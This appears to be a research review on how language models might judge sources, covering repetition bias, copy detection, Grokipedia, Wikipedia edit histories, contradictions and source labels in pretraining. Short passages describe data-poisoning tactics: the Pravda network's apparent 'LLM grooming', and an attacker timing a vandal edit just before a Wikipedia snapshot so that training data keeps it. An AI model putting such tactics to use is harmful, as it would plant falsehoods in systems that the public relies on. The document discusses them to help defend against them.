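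| Test on Gemma 3 4B | Original model | Retrained model with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Shift caused by repetition in that conflict | 45.9 points | 9.55 points |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |
| Shift caused by repetition in that conflict | 33.2 points | 7.2 points |

Retraining reduced repetition bias by 79.2% when a government source conflicted with an unsourced claim and by 78.3% when it conflicted with social media. The model kept 72.5% of its preference for government sources over unsourced claims. Before retraining, repetition was strong enough to reverse the preference for government sources in both conflicts. After retraining, that preference exceeds the remaining repetition shift by about 12 points against an unsourced claim and about 2 points against social media.

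The method nearly tripled the model's existing preference for government sources over social media, rather than only preserving it. The instruction to consider credibility is a likely cause, but the headline results combine it with retraining, so they don't show how much each contributed.

The artificial setting is a bigger limitation. Every repeated table was an exact copy, so a developer could have solved the problem by deleting duplicates before the model read them. On real pages, people reword claims, shorten them and mix them with other material. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the remedy would work with other kinds of text and tasks. The remedy would be more convincing if the same training also stopped a model from being swayed by three reworded versions of one news report, while leaving it responsive to three separate reports.

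### Finding copies in ordinary text

Software can find close copies by splitting each page into overlapping sequences of, say, five words. It then divides the number of sequences that two pages share by the number of distinct sequences across both. If a mirror copies a page with 100 sequences and adds 10 of its own, the score is 100/110, or about 91%. Comparing every pair of pages this way would take too long on a large collection, so developers usually compare short numerical fingerprints that estimate the score.

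The method is easy to defeat by changing every fifth word. No five-word sequence then survives, and the score drops to zero even though most of the text is the same. Comparing meanings instead of exact words can find such rewrites, but two people who independently describe the same power station will also write passages with similar meanings.

A program that deletes duplicates may keep the mirror and delete the original, as could happen with Olmo 3. Schuster and colleagues also warn against removing duplicates without regard to their sources. Two town halls may use identical wording to report the same election result because each counted the votes or checked the official record. Deleting one page would remove real corroboration. A safer retrieval system would group likely copies, give the model one text and list where else it appeared.

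Shared mistakes can reveal copying even when the wording differs. Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava used this idea in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009) to work out which values are correct when databases disagree, a task called truth discovery. Two websites may give the same correct date without copying, because only one date is correct. There are many possible wrong dates, so two sites are unlikely to give the same one by chance.

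To put numbers on this, suppose an independent site would give a particular value with probability p. A copying site takes a share k of its entries from the other site and finds the rest independently. When both sites give the same value, the likelihood ratio in favor of copying is:

[k + (1−k)p] / p

Two hypothetical websites list the release years of watches. Each site is right 90% of the time when it works independently, and its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong years, so each wrong year has a probability of 1%. A site that copies would take 80% of its entries from the other. Before comparing the lists, a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that one site copies the other.

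| What both sites give for one watch | p | Likelihood ratio | Chance that one site copies the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct year | 0.90 | 1.09 | 11% |
| A wrong year that many people believe | 0.08 | 10.2 | 53% |
| A rare wrong year | 0.01 | 80.2 | 90% |

If the two sites share a single rare mistake, the chance that one copied from the other rises from 10% to 90%. They would have to agree on more than 50 correct years to provide equally strong evidence. A shared popular misconception is much weaker evidence of copying, since two people might easily pick it up separately. The rare mistake should also make the reader suspicious of the sites' agreement about other watches. There is a 90% chance that one site is a copier, and a copier takes 80% of its entries from the other, so c for the next watch is about 0.72.

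However, the reader must first know which years are wrong, and finding that out is often the reason for comparing the sites. Dong and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts with a guess at the correct values, uses it to estimate each source's accuracy and the likelihood of copying, then gives suspected copies less weight and guesses again. It repeats these steps until the answers stop changing. This can correct a false majority if the copiers also share other errors that the algorithm has identified. If a dozen sites share only one mistake, the algorithm may accept it as the correct value and miss the copying.

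A shared mistake also doesn't show who copied whom, or whether both sites copied a third. Dates can help with that, as they did with the watch. The algorithm was designed for databases in which each source fills in the same fields. To use it on articles and forum threads, a system would first have to extract claims and recognize when two differently worded sentences make the same claim.

### The Pravda network

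Some publishers make copies to spread a claim. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US organization that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites attract few human readers, so the organization suggested that the network's operators might be trying to get its claims into language models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

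Researchers disagree about how well this works. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran a smaller study of four chatbots, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, and found disinformation in 5% of answers and references to Pravda sites in 8%. They attributed the references mostly to data voids, subjects on which a search finds few credible pages.

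Much of the gap between a third and 5% may come from the questions. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote, and some of its prompts took the claim for granted or asked the chatbot to write something based on it. That is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it can't show how often ordinary users would get false answers. The smaller study covered too few chatbots and questions to rule out a serious problem on other subjects.

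The two explanations also call for different remedies. If a chatbot repeats a false claim because the search returned ten copies of it, the system should group the copies and count them as one source. If the search returned a single Pravda page and nothing better, removing duplicates won't help, and the chatbot should say that it lacks good evidence. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by removing all but one copy from the search results and asking the question again. The repetition experiments make the first explanation plausible, but they don't show how often several copies reach a chatbot's input.

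Neither study can show whether the network has influenced models through their training data. A chatbot that links to a Pravda page has found it by searching, and one that repeats a claim without a link may have learned it from the Russian media outlets that the network copies.

### Grokipedia

AI-written encyclopedias make copying harder to recognize because they mix copied text with new material. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an alternative to Wikipedia written by its Grok model. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles within three days of the launch and compared them with the Wikipedia articles of the same names. They divided each article into short passages and used a language model to score how similar the two sites' passages were in meaning, with a maximum score of 1.

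About 56% of the articles carried a notice that their content was adapted from Wikipedia, and these had an average similarity of 0.90. The rest averaged 0.77, which doesn't prove copying, since articles on the same subject naturally resemble each other. Exact matches are better evidence, and Triedman and Mantzarlis found some among the articles without a notice. For example, the two encyclopedias' articles on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India both contained the phrase "Commissioned on 1996", with "on" instead of "in". As with the wrong year in the watch example, two writers are unlikely to have made the same slip in otherwise identical sentences, so it shows where the text came from, even though the year may be correct.

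Grokipedia's footnotes would not have revealed that it copied articles from Wikipedia. Only 445 of its citations, about 1 in 100,000, are to Wikipedia or its sister projects. A program could look for the adaptation notice, but some of the copied articles lack it, and the others have it at the bottom of the page, where text-extraction tools may discard it.

Grokipedia's additions need separate treatment because Wikipedia's editors never reviewed them in that form. Triedman and Mantzarlis checked both sites' citations against Wikipedia editors' list of judgments on commonly discussed sources. Among Grokipedia articles without the adaptation notice, 11.7% cited at least one blacklisted source, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia's articles are much longer and have about twice as many citations, which makes each article more likely to include a blacklisted source.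 But blacklisted sources also made up a larger share of all citations on Grokipedia (0.1%) than on Wikipedia (0.04%).

The evidence on Grokipedia's use of stronger sources is mixed. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic sites among its 100 most-cited domains and only two among Wikipedia's. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compares matching articles and finds that academic and news sources make up a smaller share of citations in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. Grokipedia's share of academic sources was smaller in 69% of 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles, and in 88% of 200 pairs on core topics collected in September 2026. The matched comparison is better evidence because a list of the most-cited domains is a poor guide to what a typical article cites.

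*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) examines what Grokipedia had written about Bill Adair, a journalism professor who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact. One article merged him with a baseball player of the same name and gave him 19 years in the minor leagues. Another was about the right man but contained 32 errors, only seven of which Grok seemed to have invented. Both articles borrowed heavily from Wikipedia, whose article on Adair had no errors, and both were labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Adair also found useful details and context in Grokipedia that Wikipedia lacked, so a system that discarded everything on the site would lose some good information. A system would do better to count the passages Grokipedia shares with Wikipedia as one source and look for separate support for the rest.

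Copies can also become outdated, as Magnus warned. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) describes a halt in the site's editing that xAI had not announced. None of its roughly six million articles had changed since April 24, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*, and Adair reports that updates resumed only in late September. If Wikipedia's editors corrected a mistake in June, Grokipedia could have kept the old version all summer. A chatbot that retrieved both pages might then have treated the difference as a disagreement between two encyclopedias, when one page was an old copy of the other.

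Chatbots cite Grokipedia, but much less often than Wikipedia. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an article on a public relations trade site, reports a count by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools. Ahrefs found 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, a ratio of about 1 to 70. The totals don't show how often an answer cited both for the same claim, which is when a reader would be most likely to count one source twice.

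Machine-written text is also entering Wikipedia. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, tracked words that language models tend to overuse, such as "crucial" and "additionally". They estimated that the models had influenced about 1% of the text in some categories by 2025, although the result varied with the words and articles they used. The estimate doesn't show how many claims came from models, because an editor might polish a sentence with a chatbot without changing any facts. But if an editor adds a chatbot's unsupported claim, a later model may find it in Wikipedia and treat it as independent confirmation of what the chatbot made up.

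## Using edit history and recorded disputes as evidence

Wikipedia's revision history can help separate a chatbot's invention from a fact that editors have checked for years. It shows when a sentence first appeared, who added it, how many later edits left it in place, whether anyone removed and restored it, and which source it cited. The Wikimedia Foundation also publishes page-view counts, which give a rough idea of how many readers have had a chance to object.

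### What survival is worth

A simple way to turn this record into evidence is to treat each view of a page as a small test. Suppose that each view has a probability q of leading someone to correct an error, and that true sentences always stay. A false sentence survives n views with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the likelihood ratio for survival is:

1 / (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.001 and a claim that a reader initially thought 20% likely, the results are:

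| Views survived | Chance that a false sentence survives | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96% | 1.04 | 21% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 7.4 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | about 22,000 | 99.98% |

Age alone is therefore a poor guide. An article with 40 views a month takes more than four years to reach 2,000 views, so a hoax on a rarely read page can last for years without much scrutiny. In Magnus's experiment, 18 of the 28 false statements added to philosophers' biographies were still there after 48 hours. If true statements always last that long, a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio for surviving two days is only 28/18, or about 1.6.

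The model also assumes that readers can recognize the error. The wrong launch year for the Casio watch lasted from 2009 to 2019, probably because few people who looked up the watch knew when it came out. Suppose that a share s of false claims are errors that no reader would notice. The likelihood ratio becomes:

1 / [s + (1 − s)(1 − q)ⁿ]

If s is 0.2, the ratio for surviving 2,000 views is about 3.2 instead of 7.4. No number of views can raise the ratio above 5, so the near-certainty in the last row of the table no longer holds.

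Editors sometimes delete true sentences too. If each view has a probability r of leading someone to delete a true sentence, the ratio in the simple model is [(1 − r)/(1 − q)]ⁿ. When r is half of q, the ratio after 2,000 views is about 2.7. When r equals q, as it might on a page where rival groups delete whatever they dislike, the ratio is 1, and survival is no evidence that a sentence is true.

### Reputation from surviving text

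Researchers computed such signals long before chatbots existed. *A Wikipedia Literature Review* (2011) describes a method that Adler and de Alfaro proposed in 2007, which became the tool WikiTrust. The method gave each block of text a trust score, on a scale such as 1 to 9, based on the article's history and the reputations of the people who had worked on it. Authors gained reputation when their edits lasted and lost it when others quickly removed them, especially if those others had high reputations.

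*Cross-language Wikipedia Editing of Okinawa, Japan* (2015) used WikiTrust to measure how much of each edit survived the next six revisions. The tool had to handle rewording, rearrangement and deletion. According to the paper, it credited restored text to whoever first wrote it, whereas a naive program would credit the whole article to an editor who restored it after a vandal emptied the page. Because WikiTrust expected spaces between words, the Japanese articles needed extra processing first.

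Six revisions can take an hour during a news event or several years on an obscure page, and an editor who fixes a comma may not have read the rest of the article. *WikiSTAR* (Ehrlich, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort a scientific article's edits by type, such as those that add new research findings. A survival measure could partly address the problem by using these labels to give more weight to edits by people who were working on the content.

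Even a perfect reputation system would measure acceptance by other editors, so a newcomer who corrects a popular myth may lose reputation when established editors reverse the change. This is another example of the entrenchment problem.

### Wikimedia's credibility signals

Wikimedia now supplies some of this information to companies that reuse its articles. Wikimedia Enterprise, its commercial data service, includes what it calls credibility signals with every article. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Data Model and Data Dictionary* lists them, and the main ones are:

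| Signal | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Revert risk | The estimated probability that editors will reverse the latest edit |
| Reference need | How strongly the article needs more citations |
| Reference risk | How unreliable the article's existing citations appear to be |
| Maintenance tags | How many warnings editors have placed in the article |
| Protection | Which users may edit the page |
| Watchers | How many users follow changes to the page |
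| Editor data | The latest editor's account age, number of edits and user groups |

These signals describe an article or its latest revision, but a chatbot usually needs to judge one sentence. According to software documentation on Docs.rs, the maintenance tags arrive as four counts: missing citations, biased point of view, unclear wording and outdated material. A company that receives a count of three missing citations still has to search the article for the sentences that need them.

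A developer could easily mistake the revert risk of a single edit for a measure of the whole article's reliability. In Wikimedia Enterprise's example data for the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics, the latest edit has a revert risk of 72%. The editor, who had made 1,632 edits, had tried to simplify the "Nations" cell in the summary box. Other editors might dislike that change, but a system that discounted the whole article of more than 214,000 characters because of this score would discard good evidence.

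Wikimedia Enterprise also explains that trust builds up over several revisions, and that a single revision can't establish much of it, even when the most trusted editor makes it. But the data for each article identifies only one earlier version and gives that version's length, not its text. A company that wanted to know how long a sentence had lasted would have to store successive versions or fetch the history separately. A more convenient format, which splits articles into sections and paragraphs, leaves out protection, watchers and the earlier version.

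The reference scores have a different weakness, which is that reference risk is close to zero for most articles. It can be used to identify a few bad articles but not to rank the rest. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Parsing Wikipedia References with Quality Scoring Models* reports that average reference risk in a random set of English articles stayed below 0.01 from 2010 to 2020. Average reference need fell from about 0.59 to 0.39 over the same period, which suggests that citations improved.

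Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* says that the signals are not judgments of accuracy, truth or quality. None of them is a likelihood ratio, so a developer would still have to calibrate them against a sample of checked claims.

### Checking an article's sources

Edit histories also contain evidence about the websites that articles cite. In *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program could predict a website's reliability from how editors treat it, without reading the website or the article. They collected the complete histories of 84,027 English articles on climate change, COVID-19, biology, history and media, along with 335,809 versions of those articles in other languages.

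For each website, they calculated 52 features, such as how many articles had cited it, how long the citations lasted and what kinds of users removed them. For the correct answers, they used editors' ratings from English Wikipedia's perennial sources list, which Triedman and Mantzarlis also used to check Grokipedia's citations. They trained the program to separate sources rated generally reliable from those rated unreliable or banned.

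With all five English topics combined, the classifier had an F1 score of 83%, averaged over the two classes. It found 82% of the unreliable sources, and 89% of the sources it marked as unreliable were listed as such. Scores on single topics ranged from 75% for history to 88% for COVID-19. On climate change, the best sign of an unreliable source was that registered rather than anonymous users made a large share of the removals. Sources that stayed in articles for most of the time after someone first cited them were more likely to be reliable.

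One of the program's mistakes was to classify ResearchGate, a site where academics share papers, as reliable because citations to it last. It is listed as unreliable because anyone can publish there, but editors often use it to link to free copies of peer-reviewed papers. The program also classified YouTube and the film database IMDb as reliable on climate change. A citation can last because it is useful for a narrow purpose, which does not make the rest of the website trustworthy.

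The high scores partly reflect the list's own influence. Wikipedia introduced it in 2018, and editors have since used it to decide which citations to remove, so the program may be detecting enforcement of the list. When D'Ignazi and colleagues used only edits from before the list existed, performance was clearly lower but still useful. With ratings from an outside organization, Media Bias/Fact Check, the F1 score fell to 61%, and only 32% of the sources that the program marked as unreliable had low outside ratings. The program therefore predicts Wikipedia's judgments better than it predicts reliability by another standard, but Wikipedia's editors consider Media Bias/Fact Check unreliable, so the result doesn't establish who is right.

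Sources are harder to rate in smaller language editions, where the average score was about 65% for medium-sized editions and varied widely for the smallest. A program trained only on English did worse than guessing in over 70% of the small-edition tests. A program trained on all languages together, with each feature converted to a rank within its own edition, did better than guessing in more than 65% of them. But the correct answers for every language came from the English list, so a local newspaper with a good reputation among its own readers might have had no rating.

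Editors' behavior can also mislead when a group takes control of an edition. D'Ignazi and colleagues cite research that found a small group of administrators dominated some editions for a time and introduced far-right bias and disinformation. False text and bad sources may survive in such an edition because the administrators protect them.

A good source is little help if it doesn't contain the claim. In *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI*, Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues (2022) built SIDE, a system that checks whether cited pages support the Wikipedia sentences that cite them. SIDE splits the cited page into passages, scores how well each one supports the sentence, and takes the highest score as the page's score. It then searches a collection of 134 million web pages for a better source. The team trained SIDE to rank the citations editors had chosen above other pages from its own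 search, so it needed no labeled examples of bad citations.

The test of SIDE mixed citations that editors had tagged as failing to support their claims with citations from featured articles, which editors select for their high quality. When SIDE flagged enough citations to catch 15% of the failures, about 90% of its flags were correct. Using featured articles probably made the test easier than one on ordinary Wikipedia articles would be. Counting the parts of a web address also worked surprisingly well, because many failed citations point to a newspaper's home page instead of an article.

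For the 10% of citations that SIDE ranked least likely to support their claims, human raters preferred its suggested replacement 70% of the time. However, the raters often disagreed with one another, and SIDE predates current language models. Xu and colleagues' study of Google's AI Overviews suggests that comparing claims with cited pages is now practical on a large scale.

SIDE assumes that the Wikipedia claim is true and looks for a source that supports it. A successful check shows only that the article passed on what its source said, so a system that judges whether the claim is true should count the two as one source.

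### When a saved copy preserves vandalism

A developer who trains a model on Wikipedia normally starts with a snapshot, a copy of every article as it stood at one moment. If a vandal changed a birth date five minutes earlier, the snapshot includes the false date even if an editor corrects it a minute later. The model may learn an error that almost no Wikipedia reader saw.

Research on vandalism has generally found that editors and automated tools remove most of it quickly, while a small share lasts for months or longer. Only a small fraction of articles should therefore contain fresh vandalism at any given moment. *Edit wars in Wikipedia* (2011) describes two detection methods that rely on people reverting offensive edits much faster than ordinary ones. Security researchers have warned that an attacker who knows when a snapshot of the site will be taken could make an edit just before then,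 so that the snapshot preserves it.

Long-lasting vandalism makes up a much larger share of the vandalism in a snapshot than of all vandalism. Suppose vandals damage each of a million articles once a year, and 99% of the damage lasts 10 minutes while 1% lasts 100 days. A snapshot would contain about 19 of the brief cases and 2,740 of the long ones. The long cases are also the ones that editors failed to notice, so a model can't rely on obvious signs of damage to reject them.

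A developer could avoid most of the brief cases by using the latest version of each article that had lasted at least a day, but this would do little about the long ones and would delay accurate news. Search systems face the same choice. Wikimedia Enterprise offers both periodic snapshots and a live feed of every revision. A system that relies on a monthly snapshot could keep serving a vandalized sentence for weeks after its removal, whereas one on the live feed would receive both the vandalism and the correction almost immediately. The live-feed system could use revert risk to hold back suspicious edits while accepting others at once.

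### Disputes over facts and disputes over wording

Removing the vandalism still leaves disagreements between editors who are trying to improve an article. Some are factual, such as whether 300 or 500 people died in a battle. Others concern wording or neutrality, such as whether to call a crowd "protesters" or "rioters". In the battle example, a model should be less sure of either number. In the crowd example, it can remain confident that the event happened but should avoid presenting a contested label as fact.

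*I Beg to Differ* (2021) explains that Wikipedia editors can mark a whole article, a section or a phrase as either factually disputed or not neutral. They can also explain each change in a short note called an edit summary. If they can't agree on the talk page, they can ask a volunteer to mediate, but only after recent and extensive discussion. A request for mediation is therefore a sign of a serious dispute, though it doesn't show which side is right.

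Reverts are easier for software to count but harder to interpret. *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia* (2015) points out that reverts and conflict are different, because editors can argue at length on a talk page without reversing each other's changes. Many reverts just remove vandalism.

Iñiguez et al. (2014), in *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment*, reduce the problem of vandalism by counting only mutual reverts, in which two editors have each reversed the other. Their measure of controversy is:

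M = E × sum over mutual reverts of min(Nᵈ, Nʳ)

E is the number of editors involved, and Nᵈ and Nʳ are the numbers of edits that each pair's two editors have made to the article. If an editor with 200 edits fights a newcomer with 5, the pair contributes 5 to the sum. If both are regulars, with 200 and 150 edits, the pair contributes 150. With only two editors, multiplying by E doubles these to scores of 10 and 300, so a vandal who has made only a few edits adds little to the score.

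This still produces one number for a whole article. Contropedia, the tool in *Societal Controversies in Wikipedia Articles* (2019), narrows the search to single sentences that contain links to other articles. It ignores vandalism and edits that only add text, because a deletion is better evidence that someone objected. In one example, a link to a list of scientists who opposed the mainstream assessment of global warming was involved in 117 reverts. Editors who accept everything in such a list could still fight over how much prominence it deserves.

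A program would therefore have to look at what changed. A number or date that switches back and forth suggests a factual dispute, while alternating adjectives suggest one about tone. Editors can also rewrite fairly stable facts many times. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that counted 39 distinct facts and 142 rewrites of them in Wikipedia's article on clean coal technology over three years. A system that treated every rewrite as a sign of doubt would trust those facts too little.

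### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Factual disputes sometimes leave two incompatible statements in Wikipedia. For *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) collected examples from articles that editors had tagged as inconsistent. They checked each tag against the article and, where necessary, its edit history and talk page, and found that only 130 of the 261 tags were valid.

A tag is useful evidence despite this error rate. If half of all such tags are valid, and the two conflicting statements are equally likely to be wrong, each has about a 25% chance of being false, which is far too high to treat either as settled. However, as Hou and colleagues note, datasets for training language models typically leave out maintenance tags such as this one.

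They turned the valid cases into 253 questions, each with two conflicting passages. In an easy case, one passage says that two monks know the recipe for Chartreuse, a French liqueur, and the other says three. In a harder one, the passages disagree about how many people survived the Lusitania, but the reader has to subtract the deaths from the number aboard to notice. An answer counted as correct only if it gave both values, said that they conflicted and did not favor either.

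Human judges scored five models' answers to 48 of the questions, first with a plain instruction to answer from the passages and then with an instruction to take contradictions into account.

| Model | Correct with plain instruction | Correct when told about contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.1% | 20.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.2% | 14.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.2% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.4% | 43.8% |
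| GPT-4 | 6.3% | 10.4% |

Most of the other answers gave only one value or argued for one over the other. Llama 3 improved mainly on obvious contradictions, where it reached 60%, compared with 17.6% on contradictions that required reasoning.

The models were much better at spotting a contradiction when asked whether there was one. GPT-4 found and reasonably explained about 88% of them. But when the researchers edited the passages to agree, it correctly reported no conflict in only 44% of cases and made one up in the other 56%. A contradiction reported by GPT-4 was therefore weak evidence that one existed, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.88/0.56, or 1.6. These models are several generations old, so the figures are more useful for deciding what to test than for judging current systems.

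Tags also go out of date and miss contradictions that nobody has noticed. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, found that editors had since resolved many of the tagged cases. The team built CLAIRE, which uses a language model to search Wikipedia repeatedly for passages that might contradict a given fact. For example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in another article gave the year of his birth, 23 years earlier. A chatbot that retrieved only the table would have no sign of the contradiction.

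The estimate that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict another fact in it came from running CLAIRE on 700 random facts. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed 23. Because roughly half its warnings were wrong, CLAIRE is better used to help people find contradictions than to identify them on its own. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with it than with their usual search tools.

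Semnani and colleagues then assembled 955 facts, of which 331 contradicted something else in Wikipedia. More than half of the contradictions involved numbers, often differing by only one. In the final test, CLAIRE had a 75.1% chance of giving a contradictory fact a higher score than a consistent one, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler program that searched once and then judged the results reached 73.0%, so repeated searching added little.

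The typical mistakes were confusing people who share a name and comparing statements about different dates. Two articles can list 9,000 and 11,000 residents for the same town and both be right if the figures are from different years. Revision dates could help with such cases, but the date of an edit isn't always the date the claim describes. An editor may add a sentence today about the population in 1990.

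### Applying the neutrality rules

A model needs to recognize which words editors would object to before it can use a neutrality dispute. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral Medium to classify 300 passages as biased or neutral. Half the passages were from before editors corrected them for bias, and half were from after. The highest accuracy in any version of the experiment was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

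Giving the models Wikipedia's policy did not help significantly. Without examples, GPT-3.5 called 83% of the passages biased, while Mistral Medium leaned towards calling them neutral. The models' explanations often relied on simple clues such as strongly subjective adjectives. The task is difficult for people too. In an earlier study that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite, participants identified the biased word in a sentence only 37% of the time.

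GPT-4 was better at rewriting biased passages. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but it also made many changes that they had not. Paid raters usually considered its versions more neutral and more fluent than the editors'. But Wikipedia editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) complained that model-written text often has a positive or promotional tone that breaks the neutrality policy.

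These tests cover only biased language. Wikipedia's policy also requires articles to represent viewpoints in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, which a model can't judge from one passage. An article could describe a fringe theory in neutral words and still give it too much space.

### Giving a model the history

No published experiment appears to have given a retrieval system an article's edit history or dispute signals and measured whether its answers became more accurate. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) has models answer questions after reading either every version of an article or only the latest. But it grades the answers against the history itself, so it tests how well a model keeps track of changing text. It doesn't show whether knowing a sentence's past helps a model decide whether to believe it.

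The closest evidence comes from *DYNAMICQA*, in which Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) used edit histories to choose questions but did not show those histories to the models. They compared facts that had never been edited in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, with facts that had been edited more than once. To write 694 questions about disputed wording or facts, they also found reverted edits in controversial Wikipedia articles and filtered out likely vandalism and mere rephrasing. Three models with about 7 billion parameters each answered every question with and without a passage supporting a particular answer.

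Llama 2 switched to the answer the passage supported in 78% of cases for unedited facts, 61% for frequently edited facts and 64% for disputed ones. The other two models showed the same pattern, with a smaller gap for disputed facts. Of the factors the team examined for Llama 2, the number of edits was the strongest predictor of resistance to a passage, ahead of the subject's popularity, but all the factors together explained only about 14% of the variation.

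Marjanović and colleagues suspect that models see several versions of a frequently edited fact in training, which makes it harder for one passage to change their answers. This is a problem when the fact has changed and the passage is up to date. But some resistance is reasonable if editors are still arguing about the answer, because one passage shouldn't settle the dispute. A model with only the passage can't distinguish these situations. A short note saying that editors updated the figure last week, or that they have reversed it nine times this month, might be enough for it to do so.

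Resolved contradictions would be good material for testing this. Researchers could show a model both original statements, with and without a summary of each one's age, page views, reverts and tags. Some runs should attach summaries from unrelated sentences, to check whether any extra detail makes the model more careful. Researchers would need to take the correct answers from original sources. If they used whichever statement survived in Wikipedia, a system could score well by treating survival as a sign of accuracy, even when editors had kept the wrong statement.

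## Labelling documents by source during pretraining

A model would receive notes about an article's history only when it answers a question. Developers can intervene much earlier by keeping each document's source attached during pretraining. One method, which Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest as a direction for research, is metadata conditioning, which means training on documents with a label, such as a web address, placed before the text.

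Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the effect of a label with an imaginary training set drawn only from Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, the model has to guess the source from the text so far, and its prediction is a weighted average:

P(next word) = P(next word | Wikipedia) × P(Wikipedia | text so far) + P(next word | Reddit) × P(Reddit | text so far)

Suppose a word has a 10% chance of coming next in a Wikipedia article and a 2% chance in a Reddit thread. If the text so far is 70% likely to be from Wikipedia and 30% likely to be from Reddit, the model should give the word a probability of 7.6%. A few chatty sentences could make Reddit seem more likely. If the document is labelled as Wikipedia, the model can give the word 10% without having to infer the source.

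A model can get better at predicting a source's text without learning whether the source is reliable. A model trained on The Onion's article under the label "theonion.com" learns what The Onion prints. To learn that The Onion's claims deserve little belief, it would also have to connect them with documents that contradict them. The experiments on implicit meta-learning suggest that ordinary training can produce this connection, but the training rule does not directly reward it.

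### A tag for facts worth storing

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) ran an early controlled test of source labels in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models from scratch on synthetic biographies of invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer. Because the details were random, the researchers could calculate how many bits of information a model must have stored to recall them. A model stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times.

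They then diluted the training text so that only one eighth of it described the people the model was supposed to learn about. The other seven eighths, the "junk", described people from a separate pool of 100 million. In some runs, they put a special token at the start of every useful biography.

| Training text | Times the model met each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts |
|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | Baseline |
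| Seven eighths junk | 100 | About 20 times lower |
| Seven eighths junk | 300 | About 3 times lower |
| Seven eighths junk | 1,000 | About 1.3 times lower |
| Seven eighths junk, useful text tagged | 100 | About 2 times lower |
| Seven eighths junk, useful text tagged | 300 | Same as baseline |

Allen-Zhu and Li compare adding the token to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph. They argue that if developers labelled all web pages this way, a model would detect on its own which sites are rich in knowledge and learn more from them.

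However, "useful" had a narrow meaning in this experiment. The junk biographies were produced the same way as the useful ones and were no less true. They were junk because each person appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. In the cases for which Allen-Zhu and Li give figures, the average was only 0.05 to 0.2 appearances per person in the pool. When the junk instead repeatedly described just 1,000 people, it did no harm. Tagging the junk rather than the useful text also worked.

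The token therefore marked facts that would come up again, whether or not they were true. On the web, that would include a widely copied hoax but exclude a museum's closure reported first-hand in only one forum post. A model that favored sites on this basis might give Wikipedia more weight only because many other sites copy it.

### Web addresses first, then plain text

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They called their method Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown, or MeCo. For the first 90% of training, they began each document with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model could use this line to predict the document, but they did not train it to predict the line. For the last 10%, the cooldown, they used documents without URLs, because most prompts don't include one.

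A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks with MeCo, compared with 55.7% after ordinary training on the same 160 billion tokens. The cooldown was essential. When every document carried an address until the end of training, the average without an address in the prompt was only 50.3%.

An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo used a third less data. This saving and the gain of one percentage point describe the same result, though the saving sounds more impressive. The method also helped models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters, although the team had the resources for only one run of each.

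One of the ten benchmarks was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers. MeCo raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%. Ordinary models reached 37.8% without source labels, with either more training text or stricter filtering, so MeCo's gain may not mean that the model had learned which sources to believe.

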